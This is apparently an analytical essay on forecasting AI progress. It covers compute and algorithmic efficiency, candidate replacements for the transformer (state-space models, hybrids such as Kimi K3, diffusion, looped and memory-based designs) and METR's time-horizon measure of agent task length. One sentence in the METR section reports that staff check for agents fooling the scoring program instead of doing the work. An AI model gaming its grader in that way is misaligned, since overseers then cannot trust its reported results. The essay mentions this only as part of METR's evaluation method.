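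Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small in AI companies' internal figures, because the companies probably compare each model with a recent predecessor. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain looks like 3.3x. Running the new methods at the first year's scale would show a gain of 2.5x, which is still fast progress. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the distortion is small, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures.

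### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

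This changes which column of the first table applies. When compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, algorithms already supply 56% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. A company that stays under 10²⁶ FLOP gets nearly all of its growth from algorithms. A tenfold multiplier is then worth closer to 15 months than nine, unless the company's algorithms are improving much faster than sixfold a year.

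It also weakens the link between electricity and the size of a single training run, since the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example could complete about 25 such runs in 100 days. Kaplan even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in one run, according to an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A power shortage would therefore still matter.

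### Faster progress without a new architecture

The acceleration that came with reasoning models needed no new architecture, only changes in how companies trained and used transformers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports it in three of four measures of ability, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, starting in April 2024.

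Pretraining loss hardly changed with the switch to reasoning models. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's AECI, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch was equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute. A single tenfold gain would have brought dates forward by about nine months without changing the trend's slope. The slope also rose, perhaps because companies kept increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which had started from a low level.

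Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. This fits the earlier flat stretch, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining result was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A forecaster could mistake this kind of catching up for the effect of a new architecture.

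In 2026, progress on measures of general ability did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss. The sharp bend in the loss curve is therefore a reason to expect somewhat faster progress, but a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't justify shortening a timeline by anything close to a factor of seven.

### Which jumps would break the trend

A trend of sixfold algorithmic progress a year already includes steady improvements such as designs that use only some of their weights for each token, more efficient kinds of attention, and better training data. A new architecture with a multiplier of three, adopted over a year when little else improved, would leave algorithmic progress below trend.

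Even a tenfold multiplier might add little. If it came on top of the usual sixfold gain, it would save the full nine months at g = 24. If it replaced that gain, the net improvement would be only 10/6, or 1.7x, which would save two months. The actual saving would probably fall between the two, because a new design makes some existing improvements unnecessary, much as the separate gains in the transformer experiments overlapped. A forecaster should therefore look for a comparison with the best current transformer, with all its refinements, at the same cost and on texts of the same length.

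An improvement in the exponent shows up more in how the multiplier changes between scales than in its value at any one scale. A lead of 1.5x at 10²² FLOP, 2x at 10²³ and 2.7x at 10²⁴ would matter more than a constant 3x, because it would reach nearly 5x at 10²⁶ if the trend continued. But the trend could flatten, so the result would justify a large revision to timelines only once someone had trained a model close to the frontier.

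Lasting learning needs a different test, because a model can appear to learn on the job by rereading its notes. A fair trial would give the same months of work to a system using the new method and to a strong transformer with good notes and the same total compute. The new system would have to increase its lead over those months without losing skills it had at the start. If more than one company got this result on ordinary jobs, the first forecaster should raise the 34% estimate most of the way to 50%.

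## The candidates to replace the transformer and how they have fared

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the transformer since 2017. By December 2026 the only ones known to have been used in a leading model were hybrids, which replace most of the transformer's attention layers and keep much of the rest of its design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their architectures, so the best evidence comes from companies, mostly Chinese, that release their models' weights.

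### State-space models and linear attention

Like an LSTM, a state-space model reads a text token by token and carries forward a fixed-size summary, called the state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update for Mamba-2, a widely used version, as

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Here x is one number from the token's vector, h is the state (a list of N numbers) and y is the output. The factor α, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old state, and the second term adds the new input. The model computes α, γ, B and C from the current token, so it can learn to retain a name and let a filler word fade. Each update overwrites the previous state, so the state stays at N numbers however long the text gets, while a transformer's cache grows 100,000-fold between ten tokens and a million.

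But the model can't recall a long text exactly. If α stays at 0.999, a token from 1,000 steps back keeps 37% of its original strength, but one from 10,000 steps back keeps only about 0.005%. Fixing α at 1 would stop the fading, but old and new entries would blur together.

Linear attention, a close relative, makes the blurring easy to see. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) derives it from ordinary attention by removing the softmax, which allows the model to add all past keys and values into one matrix S:

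Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

If keys are two numbers long and values are single numbers, storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 10 under (0, 1) gives S = (5, 10). A query of (1, 0) then correctly returns 5. Storing 20 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes S to (17, 26), and the first query now returns 17. Two-number keys have only two independent directions, so a third key has to overlap with the others. Keys of 128 numbers allow 128 separate entries. Using many such matrices raises the limit, but the limit doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

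DeltaNet reduces the damage by computing what S already returns for the new key and adding only the difference between that and the new value. In the example, S returns 11 for the third key, so the update adds 9 instead of 20, and the first query returns 10.4 instead of 17. Gated DeltaNet also fades old entries, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot, fades each channel at its own rate. No update rule can remove the limit, because a state of N 16-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁶ᴺ possible values. Once texts are long enough, some different texts must leave the model in the same state.

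Lahoti and colleagues trained transformers and several recurrent designs on the same 100 billion tokens, at four sizes up to 1.5 billion weights. At the largest size, the best version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6% on a set of language tests, and the transformer averaged 55.4%. Mamba-3's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 10.24, and the transformer's was 10.51. Enlarging the transformer from 880 million weights to 1.5 billion had improved its perplexity from 11.42 to 10.51, so Mamba-3's lead is about what the transformer would gain from roughly 20% more weights. Treated as a compute multiplier of 1.2, that lead would bring a milestone forward by about three weeks if effective compute grows 24-fold a year. This estimate may be too high, because the core computation of that version of Mamba-3 takes about twice as long in training.

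Mamba-3 can also do some computations that earlier versions couldn't. Mamba-2 did no better than chance at determining whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that Mamba-2 can shrink its old state but can't rotate it, while Mamba-3 can do both. Rotating the state half a turn for every 1 is enough to track whether the count is odd or even, and Mamba-3 scored 100% on the task.

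The purely recurrent models still had poor recall. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, they scored between 23 and 29, compared with 58.4 for the transformer, even though the texts were only about 2,000 tokens long. Lahoti and colleagues themselves predict that linear layers will mostly be used in hybrids. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the pure models Mamba, Hyena and RWKV all stayed below 15 billion weights.

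### Hybrids that keep some attention

Adding a few attention layers recovers most of the lost performance. When Lahoti and colleagues used one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, the FDA score rose to 65.9, above the transformer's, though a small change in normalization cut it to 52.4. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep full attention. Its test problem is function composition, in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, as in finding the birthplace of the manager of someone's sister. Even exponentially more linear layers added very little to what the full-attention layers could do on their own.

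AI21 Labs' Jamba combined Mamba and attention layers in 2024, and Nvidia's Nemotron models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next followed with their own hybrids. Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot published the most careful public comparison in *Kimi Linear* (2025). They used the same recipe to train a full-attention model and a hybrid with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer. Each model had 48 billion weights, used 3 billion of them per token and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, each training run took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or one four-thousandth of 10²⁶.

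*Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.2 for a full-attention transformer. On long texts it averaged 54.5 against 52.2, although it was slightly behind on three of the eight measures. The two models ran at about the same speed up to 16,000 tokens. At a million tokens the hybrid processed input 2.9 times as fast, generated output up to six times as fast and used up to 75% less cache, as expected when three in four layers have none. Moonshot chose the tests and sells the product, but it copied the training settings from the full-attention model, and that should, if anything, have favoured the transformer.

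One comparison at one model size can't show whether the lead grows with scale. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fits scaling laws to several mixtures and finds that hybrids consistently reach a lower loss than pure attention for the same compute. With large compute budgets, seven linear layers per attention layer worked well. This is better evidence than a single benchmark table, though the curves still have to hold at sizes far larger than most researchers can afford to test.

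Moonshot then scaled the design up in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a production version of Kimi Linear and counts 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, Kimi (2026), that K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

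Moonshot puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The figure includes the effects of KDA, sparser use of weights, better data and a new way of connecting layers, which SemiAnalysis says gave a 1.25x gain by itself. So even the most ambitious public departure from the standard transformer, combined with a year of other improvements, improved efficiency by less than the sixfold yearly trend for algorithms. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 2.5x probably excludes most gains from reinforcement learning. But K3 is a good example of a striking architectural change that should hardly affect a forecast.

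In November, Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro. Raschka reports that it kept the 69 KDA layers and made the other 24 sparse, so each query in those 24 selects at most 2,048 earlier positions. No layer in the text network now takes a weighted average over the whole text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* proves that a single sparse layer can't solve some problems that full attention can. However, K3.1 Pro has 24 sparse layers and can select different positions in each.

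Other recent models also keep full attention in only some layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* lists Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, some of which use attention to nearby tokens in the remaining layers instead of a recurrent state.

The memory saving is smaller in practice than in theory. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a KDA head as keeping a 128 × 128 matrix. That is 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary attention head of the same width would store for 64 tokens. But companies save money by reusing work when many requests begin with the same text, and they can reuse a recurrent state only from a point where they saved it. SemiAnalysis reports that the serving software vLLM saves K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so memory still grows with length, though slowly.

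### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked or random tokens and improves the whole sequence over several passes, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. It can generate many tokens at once and revise earlier words to fit later ones. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated over a thousand tokens a second in 2025.

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that diffusion models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary language models but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Because that gap doesn't shrink with scale, companies have little reason to switch unless they value speed above everything else. This could change if training text runs out, because other experiments have found that diffusion models gain more than ordinary ones from repeating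 the same data many times.

*The Post-Transformer Era* reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that writing one token after another prevents a model from planning. Agents that write software for 10 or 20 hours make this argument hard to defend, at least for models that can write out a plan first. The largest published diffusion models have around 100 billion weights, and no company has said that its best general model is a diffusion model.

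### Looped models and reasoning without words

A reasoning model works through a problem by generating text, so it must compress each step into tokens. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, instead feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input. The vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once. With GPT-2, a model of 124 million weights, Coconut scored 97.0% on a logic puzzle that required search, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

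Looped or recurrent-depth transformers pass each token through the same layers several times. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained one with 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. But four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so the design saves memory for weights but isn't a compute multiplier. It also needs more cache, since each pass produces its own keys and values. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) addresses this by sharing them between passes.

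The Hierarchical Reasoning Model caused more excitement in 2025. It has 27 million weights in two modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. Its developers reported 40% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 after training on about a thousand examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden puzzles and then tested which parts of the system mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size, put into the same training loop, scored within about five percentage points of the original model. Most of the gain came from repeatedly refining the answer, which any architecture can do.

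Continuous Thought Machines, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, represent information in how the activity of pairs of artificial neurons lines up over time. They can spend longer on harder inputs. Sakana demonstrated them on mazes and image recognition, so there is no matched comparison with a large language model.

### Memory that changes during use

Two Google designs aim to provide lasting learning, the ability that extra compute might not provide. Titans adds a small neural network whose weights change while the model reads. It works much like DeltaNet, which can be understood as taking one training step on each token to improve what its matrix returns. Titans replaces the matrix with a network, so it can store more complicated associations in the same space, but the space is still finite.

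Nested Learning extends the idea to several memories that update at different speeds. In Hope, the model built to test it, fast parts adapt to the current text while slower parts accumulate what proves useful and adjust how the fast parts learn. *The Post-Transformer Era* notes that the evidence comes from a model with about 1.3 billion weights, and that how to choose what to keep in long-term memory is unsolved.

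Hope beat transformers of its own size on Google's language tests, but those tests take minutes, too short to show the value of learning that lasts for months. A model that keeps changing is also harder to run as a product. The company must store separate weights for each customer, prevent one customer's mistakes from reaching another, and repeat its safety tests as the weights change. Even after a convincing research result, such a model might therefore take longer to reach users than a more efficient kind of attention did.

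### World models

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting a hidden part of a scene. One network turns the visible part into a vector, another turns the hidden part into a vector, and a third tries to predict the second vector from the first. Because the model predicts a vector instead of the missing pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

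In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model with about 1.2 billion weights, on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements with objects it had not seen. Its networks are transformers, so JEPA is more an alternative to next-token prediction as a training method than to the transformer as an architecture. No matched comparison has tested JEPA on language or programming, and success with robots would be stronger evidence about when physical work will be automated than about when AI research will be.

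### Whether the field is stuck

Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-founder of Sakana, thinks AI research is stuck in a local optimum, where any small change to the current design makes it worse, so researchers keep it even though a very different design may be better. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes his complaint that success makes it "too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly said that there are now "more companies than ideas".

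Some people who built today's models have acted on this view. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes how Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, concluded that it had not led to AGI and turned to new architectures. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, whose company Pathway is working on models that reason without words and learn from experience. Jones, Sutskever and Stamirowska all have companies that would benefit if investors agreed with them, though Tworek, at least, left a successful employer to act on his belief.

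Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, is among those who think it remains dominant because it scales and can incorporate its rivals' best ideas. Hybrids are strong evidence for this. Moonshot replaced three-quarters of its attention layers within nine months of publishing the small-scale result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field is too stuck to change. A company doesn't have to train a hybrid from scratch, since *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) converts a trained transformer by choosing which layers should keep full attention and retraining the rest. Conversion is easier because Mamba-2's update is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax, in which older tokens count for less.

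Moonshot removed attention between tokens in K3 but added it in a new place, between layers. Ordinary transformers add each layer's output to a running total, while K3 lets a layer weigh the outputs of earlier groups of layers separately. Raschka puts the training overhead at about 4%.

Kaiser's side has the better evidence so far, but that evidence doesn't rule out what Jones fears. The transformer can absorb new parts that fit into its existing stack of layers. A design that needs a different training method has to beat the transformer as a whole, and a design with a better scaling exponent may still look worse in every experiment its inventors can afford.

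In the nine years since the transformer appeared in 2017, no published design has beaten a well-tuned transformer tenfold at large scale. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened, gives a rough probability of 1 / (9 + 2), or about 9%, that one will do so in the coming year. If a tenfold gain would save nine months, ignoring that chance omits less than one month of expected savings for each year of the forecast. This estimate covers only published designs, and the small chance of a much larger gain would raise the expected savings.

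### Chips and software that favour transformers

Part of the transformer's lead comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once with a few such multiplications, while a simple recurrent model has to finish one token before starting the next. Chip designers then optimize for whatever their customers run most, which makes the transformer even cheaper to use.

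Rivals have had to adapt to use the chips' matrix circuits. Mamba-2 did so by making every number in a state fade at the same rate. It trained faster than the original Mamba, but Lahoti and colleagues say it lost some expressive power and performed worse than the original when both used the same computing resources to run. Modern linear layers also cut the text into chunks, use matrix multiplication within each chunk and pass the state only from one chunk to the next.

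Another problem is that generating text uses the hardware inefficiently. By SemiAnalysis' count, a KDA head with a D × D state needs about 7D² operations and 8D² bytes of memory traffic per token, or slightly under one operation per byte. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle over 99% of the time. Ordinary attention also wastes capacity when generating text, but engineers have spent years reducing the waste. Mamba-3 uses the idle circuits to do up to four times as many operations per token in about the same time.

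The software half of this lock-in may be weakening. Moonshot had to write its own low-level programs for KDA, and it reports that an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimizing them late in development. If AI agents can adapt an unfamiliar design to existing chips in days, the switch would delay a good rival by less than the six months in the earlier example, though new kinds of chips would still take years.

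### Detecting a change that a company keeps secret

Anyone with access to a model can time how fast it writes after 10,000 tokens and again after a million. Full attention reads 100 times as much cache after a million tokens, while a hybrid like K3.1 Pro reads far less than full attention would. A nearly constant speed therefore suggests linear or sparse attention, although a company can hide a slowdown by assigning more chips to long requests.

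Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company has moved to a largely recurrent design. If constant speed has a 70% chance of appearing in that case and a 20% chance otherwise, seeing it raises the forecaster's estimate to 28%. Even a forecaster who was certain of the move would learn little about AI timelines, because a design can be much cheaper to run on long texts without being more capable.

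Prices are weaker evidence. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million of output for K3, but a company can cut prices to win customers, and better chips and smaller models have made AI much cheaper without any new architecture. A longer context limit is also ambiguous, since sparse attention, a recurrent state or simply more memory can provide it.

The more radical designs should be easier to detect. A diffusion model might deliver text in blocks instead of a steady stream. A model that reasons without words would solve hard problems with very few billed reasoning tokens, but would still take longer on harder ones. A model capable of lasting learning would be the easiest to detect, because customers would notice it getting better at their work even after they had deleted its notes.

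Open-weight models provide a further check on whether a company has a secret replacement for the transformer. In 2017, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor was equivalent to an estimated 77-fold increase in compute. A secret design with the same advantage would put its owner about 16 months ahead at the present rate of progress. According to Moonshot's announcement, its open-weight model K3 trails the best closed models overall but performs competitively with Claude Fable 5 on chip programming. A 16-month lead is therefore unlikely among the models on sale in July 2026, though it remains possible in unreleased ones.

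### False alarms and results that would count

Several weak signals concern context length. The startup Subquadratic launched in May 2026 with a model said to take 12 million tokens. Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* that the company's next model, released on 2 December, takes 4 million. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, said that customers needed time to adjust and that they typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million. Four million is still four times what the leading companies offer, but the figure doesn't measure how well the model uses the text.

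Accelerated Understanding, a company founded by Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, claims a larger number. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the company claims its system can handle 5 trillion units of data per prompt, about 5 million times what flagship language models handle. The system uses neural operators, which learn how physical quantities change over space and time. It could be very useful for chip design or weather forecasting, but it isn't meant to write programs, and its units of physical data aren't the same as tokens of text.

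In Chong (2025), *Attention Is Not What You Need*, models of 13 to 18 million weights did worse than transformers of the same size, though their perplexity was within 10 to 15%. Live Science, in a headline in *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, reports that a system costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. A commercial model's price or running cost depends on its size and purpose, so the right comparison is with a transformer built for the same task. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model lost most of its apparent advantage in that comparison.

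The table gives, for each family, a result that would justify a sharp revision.

| Family | Largest scale or main test so far | Result that would justify a sharp revision |
|---|---|---|
| State-space models and linear attention | Under 15 billion weights without attention | A lead over the best hybrids, including on exact recall, that widens from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hybrids | 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | A gain of ten times or more from the architecture alone, with the same data and training |
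| Diffusion | Around 100 billion weights | The 16-fold deficit turning into a lead that grows with compute |
| Looped and latent reasoning | 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens | Much longer software tasks completed with the same total arithmetic, including all the loops |
| Changing memory | About 1.3 billion weights (Hope) | Months of improvement at real jobs, well beyond a transformer with good notes |
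| JEPA | About 1.2 billion weights, trained on video | Planning that transfers from video to research or programming and beats a language model there |

An independent team should be able to reproduce any of these results, because a developer can easily tune its own design more carefully than the transformer it is compared with. Hybrids are the only family that several companies have adopted at large scale. They are also the least likely to produce a surprise, since their main benefit is processing long texts more cheaply.

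## The length of software tasks that AI agents can finish

More computing power and better architectures bring automated AI research closer only if they make AI better at doing the research, much of which is programming. The best-known measure of progress in programming is METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Forecasters like the measure because it is expressed in working time, which is easier to relate to a job than a test score.

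### Timing people, then agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) sets out METR's method, which begins with skilled contractors attempting each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, mentions the task of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, which has a length of about eight hours.

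The contractors average about five years of experience but are new to the project. METR's guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

Agents then get the same instructions and six attempts at each task. A program scores every attempt, and METR's staff look for cases where the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the work. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline for each agent:

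ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the drop in the log odds of success each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

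When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45 = 0.57. That fixes the rest of the curve:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
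| 40 hours | 9% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent can be dependable at some jobs well beyond its horizon and useless at some shorter ones. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

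### From two seconds to a working week

The original paper used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and had reached about an hour by early 2025.

In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting 53, which left 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old measurements for models from before 2023. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

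The models were the same, but on the new tasks the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher, which made the trend steeper. For a milestone seven doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days brings the date forward by about eight months. A forecaster should be wary of revising a timeline over differences of that size, because the choice of tasks alone can produce them.

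The table gives the revised figures, with the one for Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
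| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but the overlap understates how sure METR can be that Opus 4.6 is better. The intervals account for how much each model's result could change on a completely different set of tasks, but both models took largely the same tasks.

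### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could complete most of METR's tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The revised suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none was longer than 30 hours. Cotra reports that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

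A rough calculation shows how much each task affects the horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, a twelfth of its 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.4. Near the 50% point, success then falls by about 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If 20 tasks lie in that range, solving one more or one fewer changes the success rate by 5 points and moves the horizon by half a doubling, or about 40%. Chance in which 20 tasks METR included would typically shift the success rate by about 11 points and the horizon by a factor of about two. METR likewise estimates that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction.

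The last model METR added to its old chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build harder ones. Building them is slow and expensive, because someone has to design a task that takes weeks, and METR then has to either pay several people to work on it for weeks or guess how long they would take.

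METR introduced a new task suite in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite contains far longer tasks and some that require judgement, on which the models still did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (about tenfold a year).

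### Telling a faster trend from noise

A curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so its good fit isn't evidence that progress is speeding up. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, have horizons 0, 1 and 2.6 doublings above the first one's. A quadratic curve passes through all three points and predicts 4.8 doublings for the next model. The best straight line misses all three slightly and predicts 3.8. If the next model is at 4, the line was the better forecast, and most of the bend was noise.

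Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026. It took four measures of ability, including its own index and METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI then compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of results, added another observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. It also left out observations in turn to check whether a ranking of the curves depended on any one AI model.

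On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave better forecasts than a single line. There was a sudden jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A single line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

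The two-line description has the benefit of hindsight, since nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. Several curves that keep bending upwards also did well. The most important question for a long forecast is therefore still open, namely whether growth will stay at its new, faster rate, as the two lines imply, or keep speeding up, as the curves imply.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, attributes the tenfold yearly growth to companies using more compute for reinforcement learning, and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's compute, its share can grow tenfold and then nearly tenfold again, but after that it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. By November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold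 a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared, though it could still come in 2027.

### One model above the line

The release of Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of how much weight forecasters should give to a single model. In May 2026, before METR published its figure, Todd estimated the length of tasks the model could finish from Anthropic's internal ability index, which had tracked METR's results fairly well. The estimate was about 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%, which would mean six months of progress in two months.

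Todd gave four possible reasons. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a period behind the trend. Second, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't repeat every few months. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Third, AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue. Fourth, AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research enough to affect the result. Todd thought the first two were most likely and proposed watching the 80% horizon, because METR could still measure a horizon of six hours but not one of 40.

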